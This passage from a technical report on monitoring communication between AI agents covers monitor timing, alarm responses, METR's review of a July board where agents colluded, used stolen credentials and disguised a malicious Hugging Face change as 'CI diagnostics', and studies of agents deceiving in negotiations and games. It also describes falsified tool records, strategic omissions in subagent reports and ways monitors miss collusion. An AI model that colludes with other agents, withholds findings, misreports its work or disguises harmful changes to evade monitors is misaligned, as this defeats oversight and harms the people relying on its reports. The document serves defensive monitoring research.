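Only a monitor that checks messages before delivery can keep a harmful one from its recipient. But every message has to wait, and the delays add up when agents depend on each other's replies. The longest chain in the original invoice example has four messages: the orchestrator's instruction, the payment subagent's question, the price subagent's answer and the payment subagent's report. Gemma 4 takes 9.5 seconds to check each message, so it would add 38 seconds. A faster computer would reduce this delay, but Gosmar and Dahl, who ran model judges on a laptop, considered them too slow there to block interactive traffic. A gateway can also become a bottleneck, or stop all communication if it fails.

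Checking early has a further disadvantage, which is that the monitor can't yet see what a message will lead to. SAIGuard tries to predict it. It adds the message to a numerical model of the network, estimates how the message's influence would spread over several rounds, and compares the result with what it learned from harmless runs. It flags the message if the reconstruction error exceeds

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

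Here the median is the median error in harmless runs, and MAD is the median distance of those errors from it. This works like a limit of three standard deviations, but a few extreme values can't distort it.

In tests with eight agents, three of them under attack, attacks succeeded 35% of the time with no defence and 5% with SAIGuard. The best method that isolated agents after seeing their output reduced the rate to 17%. But the systems also differed in how they detected and responded to attacks, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from acting early. The simulation made a small difference, with SAIGuard's F1 falling from 0.99 to 0.96 without it in one test.

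**A monitor can run alongside the work**, reading a copy of each message while the agents carry on. The agents lose no time, but a message can do harm before the monitor reaches a verdict. *Cadence* (2026) describes this risk in Wink, a monitor that inspects coding agents at fixed intervals while they keep working. A serious error can become impossible to undo before an inspection ends. How much a delay matters depends on the message. Ten seconds could matter a great deal when a message tells another agent to delete a file. It would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, where agents extracted data about 19 hours after the credentials appeared on the board.

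A review **after the run** doesn't slow the agents either, and a slow, expensive model can read everything together. It may be the only chance to notice a pattern that took the whole run to develop. It can't undo a payment, but it can lead to new rules and show which other agents acted on a bad message.

Developers can combine these timings. ClawSentry checks actions before they happen and also examines their results, which it uses in later decisions. The first check applies fixed rules and passes only unclear cases to a model, and then to an agent that can look for evidence but can't change anything. The model and the agent together handled 13.8% as many cases as the rules did, and the agent alone handled 1.4% as many. In one test with hidden malicious instructions, ClawSentry cut the attackers' success rate from 40% to 3%, while the monitored agents' success at their proper tasks fell by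 less than one percentage point.

For most systems it would be sensible to deliver ordinary messages at once but make irreversible actions wait until the monitor has caught up. The invoice subagents could then exchange messages without delay, and only the payments would have to wait.

### Deciding what to do about an alarm

The mildest response is to log the alarm. This costs the agents no time and lets the monitor act on several weak signals together. *AgentTether* (2026) uses a moving average of recent scores so that one odd step doesn't trigger an intervention:

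averageₙ = a × scoreₙ + (1 − a) × averageₙ₋₁

If a = 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 and the average starts at zero, one score of 0.9 raises the average to only 0.27, and it takes three such scores in a row to raise the alarm. This delay suits vague signs, such as an agent drifting from its task. It would be a mistake for stolen credentials, since one message is enough to do the damage.

Asking the sender to explain a suspicious message can clear up a misunderstanding with one more exchange. But the subagent may already have ended, and a new copy would have to guess why the message was written. An agent that meant to mislead can also invent an explanation, and it learns from the question what the monitor noticed.

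Holding the message prevents harm while somebody investigates, but agents that need the message have to wait. If someone tampered with a message on the way, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again, so an uncompromised sender can keep working. This won't help if the sender is the source of the problem, because it may reword the same content to look harmless.

**Isolating the agent** stops whatever it might do next, including anything the monitor would have missed. In the Sentinel prototype, the Coordinator quarantines an agent and the system silently drops its messages, which could leave other agents waiting for replies. If the agent is the orchestrator, the whole job stops. Isolation also doesn't affect agents that have already read the isolated agent's messages. By the time someone cut off the founder of the July board, the agent that became its main organiser might already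 have had the founder's file.

Other papers propose gentler responses. *SoK* (2026) recommends revoking a suspected agent's short-lived credentials and only simulating its actions while investigators keep a record of its state. *SentinelAgent* distinguishes a faulty agent, which a developer might reset, from a faulty exchange, which may need only a filter on one route. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a compromised agent's internal numerical states to help restore it to normal work, which requires access to the model's internals.

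A human reviewer can consider things that nobody wrote into the monitor, but may take minutes or hours to respond. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: a person approves each important action in advance, reviews results afterwards, or steps in only when a risk signal appears. The third takes the least of people's time but relies on the monitor to detect the problem. A person can also make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. It would help to send the reviewer the earlier messages that make the alarm serious, and to hold the risky action until someone answers.

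The right response depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the message is harmful, L is the loss that the response would prevent and C is the cost of responding to a harmless message, a response is worth making when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a fraudulent payment would cost the firm $5,000. If delaying a genuine payment costs $20, the firm should hold the payment whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 0.4%. If isolating the subagent and repeating its work costs $500, the firm should do so only when the chance exceeds about 9%. Before using these thresholds, the firm would have to check how often messages with a given risk score turn out to be harmful, because a judge's score isn't a probability, as Qwen3's results show.

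It may also be unwise to choose a response automatically based on the type of attack the judge reports. Gemma 4 flagged 44 of the 50 impersonation attacks but put only eight in the right category.

### Following the message about invoice 42

Suppose the firm checks messages with rules and statistics that work instantly, a model judge that reads messages while the agents work, and a graph of each run's messages and tool use. Payments of held invoices must wait for all four checks. The subagent sends its message: "The supplier confirms the new account on invoice 42. OK to pay."

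1. **Rules.** The message contains no password and no attempt to override instructions. It goes through.
2. **Statistics.** It is 12 words long, and the subagent is supposed to report to the orchestrator. Nothing is unusual.
3. **Model judge.** Read alone, the message looks like an ordinary report from a subagent whose job is to clear up held invoices. When the judge also reads the messages of 2 April, it finds the instruction to hold the invoice until someone phoned, and the price subagent's remark that the price was 30% above contract. The new message mentions neither a phone call nor the price. The judge flags it.
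4. **Graph.** The subagent never consulted the supplier register or used a telephone. It opened invoice 42, sent an email to the address printed there and received a reply. Whoever sent the invoice has therefore vouched for their own bank account.

The monitor keeps the payment on hold and asks the subagent how it got the confirmation. The subagent truthfully answers that it came by email. An employee then receives the message, the earlier instruction and the record of the email, and phones the supplier on the number in the register. This takes an hour and delays only one payment.

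The subagent might instead have written, "I phoned the supplier, who confirms the new account and the higher price." That would have seemed to answer all of the judge's concerns, and the judge might well have let the message pass. Only the graph, which shows no phone call, would have contradicted it.

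## Reviewing more messages than people can read

Resolving one doubtful message about invoice 42 took an hour and a phone call. METR's three investigators had six days to review a board with tens of thousands of messages, along with the far longer transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They had AI agents do most of the reading and were frank about how well that worked.

### How METR read the July board

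A search for the "zz" at the start of agents' messages first cut the 20 million entries in the board's part of the package store to 1.2 million. Software then reassembled files that had been split into pieces, which left about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR examined the 18.8 million entries it had set aside and found no deliberate communication. But a random sample suggested that over 90% came from agents trying to cheat on cyber tasks in other ways. So the filter worked well for finding messages but would have worked very poorly for finding misconduct. METR also could decode only about 4,500 of the files, and looked inside far fewer.

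The transcripts were a much bigger problem because METR had about 1,300 of them, often many millions of tokens long. If we assume they averaged five million tokens, they would total 6.5 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read them all. A model could read them in about 16 minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed METR.

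METR therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. Its main method was a "sweep", which looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records:

1. The model read every transcript, one context window at a time. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest. If it needed more context, it searched the transcript or told a subagent to read the whole thing.
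3. The analysis agent wrote up its conclusions and the most noteworthy examples.
4. The investigators read what they could of these reports and checked some of the examples themselves.

METR ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts. It estimates that the whole investigation used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, or nearly $6 for each message and file on the board. The model's safety filters interfered with the work until OpenAI gave METR access without the cyber attack filters. A developer who relies on another company's model might not get such an exemption.

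Even then, the investigators ran out of time to read the reports. The AI agents that read the transcripts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight what mattered most. METR had no time to make much use of the final results of three sweeps, which covered joint projects, team structures and attempts to evade security checks.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

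Some of the errors were basic. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Other errors came from the searches. The first sweep for deception missed the falsified tool records, which METR found only during follow-up work. METR then added a sweep for tampering, but that also missed some cases. The results also depended heavily on how a search was worded. A strict definition of interest in transcript tampering matched about 20% of agents, while earlier, looser definitions matched about 50%.

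The sweep for agents that considered alerting a person was easier to handle because it produced only ten hits. Between three and six were genuine. That is a poor success rate, but people can check ten hits by hand, which they can't do when a search returns thousands.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Better prompts helped somewhat. But no human team could have covered the same material in six days, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of it unread.

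GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to side with the agent whose transcript it was reading. After one analysis agent gave too mild an account of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, METR had a second one review the case, and the second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. It reasoned that the agent that made the change had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board, and might have believed it had the owner's approval too. But those other agents were also attackers, so they had no authority to approve the change.

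METR doesn't explain why this happened. One possibility is that a transcript contains the agent's reasons for each step but rarely the objections of anyone it harmed, so a reader with no other source might accept those reasons. The reader and the writer may also have been too alike. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last batch OpenAI supplied, and the rest came from another OpenAI model.

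A developer could find out which explanation is right by giving the same transcripts to an unrelated model. If that model also sides with the agents, the developer should probably add other evidence, such as the task's rules and a record of what happened to the target. If it doesn't, the developer should change the reader.

METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or been deliberately misleading. Instances of the same model had joined the July board and worked with other agents on things they knew were unwanted, and METR worried that reading about this collusion might encourage more of it. METR noticed no specific lies but wasn't confident that it would have noticed them.

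Checking a few examples catches carelessness much better than deception. A careless reader makes mistakes throughout, so a modest number of checks will probably reveal some, but a deceptive reader could be accurate about everything except the few entries that matter. METR's investigators mostly read passages that analysis agents had picked out for them. They also read some passages chosen at random or suggested by OpenAI's researchers, which is a partial safeguard because the analysis agents did not choose them.

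### How much smaller the messages are than the transcripts

Reading only the messages would have been far less work. If the 63,000 messages averaged 100 tokens each, they would total 6.3 million tokens, about as much as one long transcript. At the five million tokens per transcript assumed earlier, the transcripts together would be about 1,000 times as long as the messages. At $5 per million tokens, a model could read all the messages once for about $32.

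Agents sent one another about 17 pieces of files for every message, so a reviewer who reads only the messages skips most of what they sent.

Messages are short partly because they leave out how the sender reached its conclusion. The main board's first message is 47 characters long, but the agent that posted it had worked for about seven hours since discovering that it could create folders.

In another case, someone who read only the board could have learned that one agent took over another's task, but not how it weighed the decision. A team of agents had put an altered program in a shared store, and only one of them was supposed to write to that copy. The copy vanished and the responsible agent went quiet. A teammate considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the copy missing, tested its own backup, and looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation.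 It then announced a countdown on the board and, when no one vetoed it, uploaded the backup. The responsible agent later thanked it.

METR often needed this background to understand the messages at all. For each context window, it had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read and responded to. METR then matched the two sets to build a database of each message's writer, readers and context. The database contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than agents had posted, probably in large part because it counted failed attempts to post.

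Most of the cost of reading messages therefore comes from the context they need. If each of the 63,000 messages needed 20,000 tokens of surrounding transcript, reading them all once would take about 1.3 billion tokens and cost $6,300 at the same assumed price. That is about 200 times the cost of reading the messages alone, but still far less than METR's full investigation used.

### Reading time, false alarms and samples

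The next three calculations are illustrations. They use volumes close to those of the July board, but the reading speed, the error rates and the number of harmful messages are assumptions.

**Reading everything.** At 30 seconds each, 63,000 messages take

63,000 × 30 seconds = 1,890,000 seconds = 525 hours,

which is about 13 weeks of full-time work for one person. Thirty seconds is optimistic for messages that METR found hard to interpret even with help. At five minutes each, the job would take more than two and a half years.

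**Reading only what a monitor flags.** Suppose 1 in 1,000 of 70,000 messages is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 0.11:

- Harmful messages flagged: 70 × 0.84 ≈ 59
- Harmless messages flagged: 69,930 × 0.11 ≈ 7,700

The monitor misses 11 harmful messages, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Its error rates are close to those of Gemma 4 in the test of Sentinel Agents, but most alarms in that test were correct because half the messages were attacks.

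Checking only the flagged messages would still save a person a lot of time. At 30 seconds each, the flagged messages take about 65 hours to check, while all 70,000 take 583. But the person would see about 130 false alarms for every real one and might start dismissing alarms too quickly. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes this problem in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and teams routinely miss critical signals. It reports that 71% of analysts in security operations centres experience burnout.

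Unlike in this example, most messages on the July board served some attempt to cheat or hack, so a monitor with an 11% false-positive rate would have been adequate there. Monitoring is harder when a system nearly always works properly.

**Reading a random sample.** If 10 of 63,000 messages matter and a person reads a random 1%, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The person would have to read about 4,200 messages for a 50% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and about 16,300 for a 95% chance. Finding one may lead to the others if all ten belong to one conversation, but if they are unrelated, the person will probably miss most of them.

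### Choosing what to leave unread

Random sampling is much better at measuring common behaviour than at finding rare events. If 10% of messages contained a certain kind of shortcut, a sample of 630 would include about 63 of them and estimate the true share to within two or three percentage points. Reviewers also don't need to predict where problems will appear, and agents can't avoid being sampled by learning what reviewers look for.

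Network security teams accept this weakness. They may log only 1 in every 1,000 packets, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. At that rate, a reader of the July board's 63,000 messages would have had about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of any given ten. But sampling all 20 million entries in the board's part of the store at the same rate would have produced 20,000 entries, about 1,200 of them from the board. A sparse sample can therefore reveal an unsanctioned channel, even if it will probably miss the most dangerous message in it.

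Risk-based selection concentrates on the messages that could do the most damage. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring an agent that checks loan applications more closely than one that summarises meeting notes. They complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. A developer using subagents might read every message that leads to a payment and very few of the others.

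Someone has to decide in advance what is risky, and may get it wrong. Many developers would have put a store of software packages in the lowest-risk category. OpenAI chose its first set of transcripts from the July incident by looking for known signs of the intrusion, and that set missed most of the activity for a similar reason.

A developer can also select messages by how much they changed their readers' behaviour. METR rated each message this way and found that a small part of the traffic had most of the influence. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 90% of the messages rated highly important concerned the attack on Hugging Face, compared with 60% of all messages. Selecting messages this way would have shown a reviewer the board's priorities more clearly, but only after agents had acted on the messages.

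A cheap filter can screen the messages so that an expensive reader sees only those that look suspicious. Suppose a better monitor rereads the roughly 7,750 messages that the filter flagged. If it keeps 95% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones, it passes on 56 real problems and about 150 false alarms, which a person can read in under two hours.

Any large system will probably need to run a light check on every message and the full analysis only on suspicious ones, because this saves so much work. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used the same approach for its constitutional classifiers, which check its models' output for policy violations. It cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

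However, the second monitor never receives the 11 harmful messages that the first one missed. The example also assumes that the second monitor can identify the first one's false alarms. If both run on similar models, the same wording may cause both to raise false alarms, and the person will still have thousands of messages to read. It makes sense to set the first monitor to flag even doubtful messages, use a different kind of model for the second, and have someone read a few of the messages that the first one discarded.

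Developers can also limit how much agents send. If N agents share reviewers who have H hours a day and need t seconds per message, each agent can send

3,600 × H / (N × t)

messages a day before the reviewers fall behind. Three people who each read for six hours a day at 30 seconds per message could keep up with 1,200 agents if each sent no more than 1.8 messages a day. The invoice subagents would already struggle with that, since the price and payment subagents each sent two.

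A looser limit may still help by cutting repetition. But agents that can't send another message may put more into each one, move the details into a file, or look for another channel. They may also withhold a warning to save their allowance, so it would be sensible to exempt reports of problems from any limit.

### Summaries of summaries

Sampling and filtering leave most messages unread, but summaries let a person read a little about everything. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic used summaries to watch for misuse when it let Claude operate a computer. They worried about harm that appears only across many requests. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a filter that checks each request alone can't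 distinguish the two.

Their method has two levels:

1. A model summarises each interaction, including what the user wanted and what happened as a result. An interaction can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and its summary is a few hundred.
2. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window. A model reads them together, usually for a single user, and describes the overall pattern and any potential harm. It also cites representative interactions and assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person looks at the case.

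The instructions describe known kinds of misuse and also tell the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. That is how it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. Apart from people deliberately testing the system, the worst misuse Anthropic found was a small amount of advertising spam.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% accurate enough to judge whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These are good results for a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But at that rate, a second-level report based on 300 summaries would draw on about 12 that aren't accurate enough. Sumers and colleagues found the second level highly reliable in practice, but had no comparable ratings for it. It is harder to assess because it draws broader conclusions.

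The citations let a reviewer check a conclusion without reading everything. When a report suggested misuse, Anthropic's reviewers read the cited interactions and also a random sample, so they didn't depend entirely on the model's choice of evidence. But they did this only for reports that suggested misuse, so a person might never see a reassuring summary of something harmful.

Details can also disappear as they move up the levels. If each level has an 80% chance of keeping a small but important fact, the chance that the fact survives three levels is

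0.8³ ≈ 51%.

The real figure depends on whether the summariser recognises the fact as important. A model summarising thousands of invoices would probably treat the four faint scans as trivial. A summariser that adopts the agent's point of view would be even more likely to leave them out.

For subagents, it matters which messages the summariser reads together. Anthropic usually groups interactions by user. Grouping subagents' messages by job would keep together the messages that jointly raise the suspicion about invoice 42, which grouping by agent would separate. Summarising transcripts would also be better than summarising messages where the developer can afford it, because the scans are mentioned only in the delivery subagent's transcript.

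Someone could also try to manipulate the summariser by planting instructions in the text it reads, so Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact prompt secret. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text, because a short account of what a user did can be as sensitive as the full record.

### The scale inside AI companies

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments in July involved at least tens of thousands of agents.

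On the July board, about 1,200 agents sent 63,000 messages in roughly five days, or about 10 per agent per day. If 30,000 agents wrote at that rate, they would send more than 300,000 messages a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each would require about 330 people working eight-hour days. The three reviewers in the earlier example could keep up only if each agent sent one message every two weeks. Anthropic's agents may write to one another much less than the July agents did, but reading even a tenth of the traffic would take more than 30 people.

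Few cases in Anthropic's monitoring reach a person. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system examines agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach people.

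OpenAI described a similar reduction in March 2026. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported independently, which is encouraging, although employees can report only the cases they notice.

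Fifty transcripts a week is few enough for a small team to read each one carefully. The figures don't show how many of the other 99,950 also deserved a person's attention, and a small random check wouldn't be enough to tell. If people read 50 of those at random and found nothing serious, as many as 6% could still plausibly be serious, or nearly 6,000 transcripts a week. If they did this every week for a year and still found nothing, the plausible maximum would fall to about 115 a week.

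## Judging whether messages reflect what subagents are thinking

A reviewer who has time to read a message closely still has to decide whether to believe it and whether it leaves anything out. The wording often doesn't help. In the invoice example, the delivery subagent told the orchestrator, "I found a receipt for all 60 invoices." A subagent could send exactly that sentence in at least five situations:

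| Kind of message | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| Honest compression | The subagent opened 60 clear receipts and left out their dates and file names. |
| Honest error | It mistook a supplier's delivery schedule for a receipt, so it really found 59. |
| False report | It opened 40 files, stopped, and claimed to have found all 60 receipts. |
| Strategically bland report | It found 60 receipts, saw that four were too faint to show what had arrived, and kept quiet to avoid more work. |
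| Agreed hidden meaning | It found the receipts, but it and another subagent have agreed that this sentence also means "don't look into the deliveries". |

The report in the example was strategically bland. The firm needs to know which kind of report it has received because each calls for a different response. A subagent that mistakes a schedule for a receipt needs clearer instructions. If a subagent lied about opening files, the firm should also go back over its other reports.

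Honest error is probably the most common problem in ordinary business systems. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the risk to organisations came from agents' limited abilities, not strategic deception. Agents misinterpret one another's messages and lose information when they pass it on. The incidents of 2026 make deception harder to dismiss, but a reviewer who assumes bad intent will still often be wrong. Having a second subagent repeat the work is only a partial safeguard, because agents built on similar models tend to have the same weaknesses and may make the same mistake.

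Real omissions don't always fit neatly into one row. The price subagent left out the bulk price on invoice 23 because it misjudged the price's relevance, not to avoid the consequences of mentioning it.

### The message that nobody sent

Suppose the delivery subagent also noticed that the receipt for invoice 42 was dated two days before the order, but didn't report it because its job was to find receipts. The payment subagent already suspected that invoice and could have used the information. Even a careful reading of the message log would not reveal the omission, because the delivery subagent sent no message about the date.

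A real case of this kind occurred in July. METR found an agent that seemed to consider keeping a method off the message board, because other agents might rush to use it and people might then fix the weakness the method relied on. METR learned of this from the agent's chain of thought. Someone who read only the board would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

A developer can make some omissions visible by requiring every subagent to answer a question such as "Did you notice anything odd outside your own task?" at fixed points. A missing answer then shows up in the log, and an agent hiding something has to write a false "no". But an agent may still fail to recognise that an odd date is worth mentioning.

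### Why omissions are harder to judge than lies

The firm can refute a false report by counting the receipts. If the subagent claims 60 and the folder contains 56, the claim is wrong, whatever the subagent was thinking. The bland report passes this check because its count of 60 is correct. To show that it was misleading, a reviewer must find out what the subagent left out, whether the subagent knew about it, and whether it mattered.

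Omission alone is almost no evidence of deception, since every summary leaves something out. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents traded in experimental markets and wrote both private and public comments. The private comments averaged 83.5 words and the public ones 40, and the private version was longer 94% of the time. A monitor that flagged every case where an agent wrote more in private than in public would therefore flag nearly everything.

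The delivery subagent could also use its instructions to excuse the omission. The orchestrator asked for a receipt for each invoice and a brief report of exceptions, and the subagent could argue that a faint receipt is still a receipt. Deliberate vagueness is even harder to prove. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that monitors that saw the full public conversation still missed many exchanges between colluding agents.

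The best remedy is often to ask a narrower question, such as "How many of the 60 receipts clearly show the quantity delivered?" The correct answer is 56 if the other scans are all legible, so the subagent must either disclose the problem or give a number that somebody can check. This works only when the developer can predict what might be missing, but many routine jobs go wrong in familiar ways.

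### Four checks

The most direct check is to compare the message with the sender's chain of thought. The delivery subagent wrote privately that mentioning the scans would mean a second round of work, "so leave them out". This shows more clearly than any other check could that the subagent knew about the problem and why it didn't report it.

Finding nothing suspicious in the chain of thought is much weaker evidence, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes private reasoning as a record of what agents represented as relevant just before they acted, but doesn't claim that it reveals hidden mental states with certainty. A revealing passage may still need interpretation. One July agent reasoned that a different way of loading some code would look less suspicious, and METR's analysis agent argued that it meant less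 suspicious to an automatic filter, not to people.

A reviewer can also **compare the message with what the sender did**. If the file server shows that the delivery subagent opened only 40 files, it can't have inspected all 60 receipts it reported. If it opened all 60, including the four faint scans, it at least had the chance to notice the faint ones. This check works without a chain of thought and is good at exposing dishonest reports and honest errors, but it can't tell them apart when the sender had the right evidence and reported it wrongly. It also needs records that the subagent can't alter.

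In July, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. It submitted the change as a draft, which others can inspect before accepting, and asked people not to merge it. It titled the draft "Draft: CI diagnostics" and summarised the change as "isolated diagnostics". This would look routine to a programmer, since CI (continuous integration) is the automatic building and testing of code. Another agent described a malicious configuration file as a "standalone metadata test". Nobody could have recognised either change as malicious from its description alone, but comparing the description with the code would have exposed the mismatch.

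METR's analysis agents still played down the deception in the repository case, though METR has no specific evidence that they did so on purpose. They had the necessary information and judged it badly, so giving them more of the record might not have helped.

Splitting the task might have helped. One reader could see only the code and report what it does, while another could see only the description and report what the code is supposed to do. A third could compare their reports. None would read the agent's justification for the change, so none could adopt it. METR didn't test this arrangement, which would require three readings instead of one.

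The third option is to **change or remove the message** and see whether the recipient behaves differently. This can show that a message influenced a decision, or that an omitted fact would have changed it. If a harmless rewording alters what the recipient does, that can also be evidence of a hidden meaning, though this method can't reveal the sender's motive.

Finally, a reviewer can **look for behaviour that the message doesn't explain**. Suppose the payment subagent reads "I found a receipt for all 60 invoices" and immediately stops checking the bank account on invoice 42, even though the message has nothing to do with bank accounts. The two subagents may have a private code or an unlogged channel, or the payment subagent may have found an innocent reason to stop when it read the supplier register. This check shows only that something other than the message's plain meaning influenced the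 recipient.

Copies of one model will often behave in ways their messages don't explain, because they can infer a lot from very few words, as the July agents often did. A reviewer should first look at what else the recipient read, and then give the same message to a fresh copy that has had no contact with the sender. If the fresh copy behaves the same way, a private agreement between the two subagents is a less likely explanation.

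### Working through the third check

Suppose the firm opens the March folder after the payments and finds the four faint receipts. They belong to invoices 8, 19, 33 and 51. The firm wants to know whether the delivery subagent's silence made any difference, so it restores the orchestrator to the point just before it received the report. It disconnects the payment system, changes the report and runs the orchestrator 20 times with each version. It needs many runs because a model can make different choices from the same input. The results here are invented:

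| What the orchestrator receives | Runs in which it pays all four invoices |
|---|---|
| The original report | 20 of 20 |
| "Each of the 60 invoices has a receipt." | 20 of 20 |
| The original report, plus "Receipts 8, 19, 33 and 51 are too faint to show what arrived." | 2 of 20 |
| No report on deliveries | 0 of 20 |

The orchestrator never pays without a delivery report, so it relies on the message. The extra sentence stops it from paying all four invoices in 18 of 20 runs, so the omission very probably mattered. In general, an omission matters to a recipient if

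decision(message) ≠ decision(message + omitted fact).

Rewording the report makes no difference, so there is no sign that the orchestrator responded to a code in the exact wording. But 20 runs can't rule out a small effect. If rewording changed the decision 14% of the time, the chance of seeing no change in 20 runs would still be

0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%.

The firm would also have to repeat this part of the test with the other subagents, because a hidden message might be meant for one of them.

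The same method can clear a subagent of suspicion. The payment subagent didn't mention that two accounts had looked wrong at first because the register misspelled the suppliers' names. If adding this fact never changes the orchestrator's decision, the subagent probably left it out to shorten the message, not to mislead.

The test measures what matters to the recipient, which may not be what matters to the firm. The orchestrator might pay invoice 23 even after learning about the bulk price, but that could just mean it is careless about small discrepancies. The firm should therefore also show the fuller report to an accountant.

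The test also can't find an omission that nobody knows about. The firm could write the extra sentence only because somebody had already opened the receipts. Someone has to find the omission first, by inspecting the folder at random or searching the chain of thought.

*Phantom Consensus* (2026) uses a similar design to study groups of agents. Each agent reads a case and the other agents' public comments. It then chooses to proceed, block the proposal or defer it for review, and guesses what the others privately think. Later it sees their private decisions and chooses again. If it changes its mind, the public comments may have left out something important. It might also have changed its mind because it considered the case twice, so a developer who copies the design should include a control group that sees the same public comments both times.

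### What agents write privately and what they tell others

Several experiments have recorded agents' private reasoning alongside their messages. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. When demand was high, the buyer could gain by pretending it was low, because the seller might then settle for less.

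A language model compared the private reasoning with the messages in 13,023 turns, covering both buyers and sellers:

| Mismatch | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The agent appeals to fairness but reasons only about its own interests | 56.5% |
| It hides or understates its expected profit | 14.1% |
| It claims a constraint that doesn't exist | 9.4% |
| It calls an offer final but intends to keep negotiating | 0.7% |

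The first figure is less worrying than it sounds, because an agent can offer a fair price for selfish reasons. The second is closer to what would worry the invoice firm. Liang and Xu did not have people validate the model's labels, which they describe as exploratory. The rates also varied widely by company. OpenAI's models showed the fairness mismatch in about 39% of turns, compared with 51% to 73% for the other two companies' models.

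On average, buyers withheld information about demand in about 47% of their turns. High-demand buyers misrepresented it in 4.0% of turns and low-demand buyers in 1.4%. These results suggest that a monitor that looks only for false statements would miss most of what agents keep to themselves. Withholding is legitimate in a negotiation, though, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that half the messages were deceptive.

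The classifier seems to have judged some turns differently when it had access to the reasoning. It judged that high-demand buyers were posing as low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns when it could read both the reasoning and the message, compared with 4.0% when it classified only the messages. The two classifications used different categories, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much buyers concealed in their messages. This posing was more common among the most capable models (11.1% of turns across all buyers) than among the weakest (4.5%).

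*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) gave a seller agent a clearer reason to disclose, because the seller knew about a transmission fault. Every seller model withheld this when it threatened the sale. A monitor that compared the seller's reasoning with its messages flagged between 83 and 179 deceptive events per 100 negotiations, depending on the models. One negotiation can contain several events, so these figures aren't percentages. Deception didn't increase directly with model size, but the paper suggests that larger models may be better at masking it. If so, the monitor would have undercounted their deception.

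*Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a bargaining conversation in which an agent reasoned privately that a deal would bring a gain, then claimed the opposite in its public message. This case is unusually easy to catch because the two statements contradict each other. The transmission fault is harder to catch because the monitor has to notice that something in the reasoning never reaches the buyer.

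Social-deduction games also produce a lot of evasive language. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which most players complete tasks while "impostors" try to eliminate them without being identified. The agents were based on Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. Their deception mostly took the form of vague or hedged statements, and outright lies were rare. They became more deceptive under social pressure, though this didn't reliably help them win. Asking a suspected subagent to explain itself may therefore produce a vaguer answer, because the question puts it under pressure. A question that requires a number leaves less room for vagueness.

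But lies are common in some settings. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for work by submitting bids, and their deception rate was above 0.84 even when the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicitly allowing deception raised GPT-5's "deception density" from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't win it more bids. Much of the difference between settings may be because a bidder has to make claims about itself, while an impostor can often get by saying little.

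Researchers can also study deception without using agents' private reasoning. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of the game Mafia and guess which two players were the mafia. The paper treats less accurate guesses as evidence of better deception. This method avoids disputes about what an agent was thinking, but it treats everything the mafia say as a lie, including true remarks.

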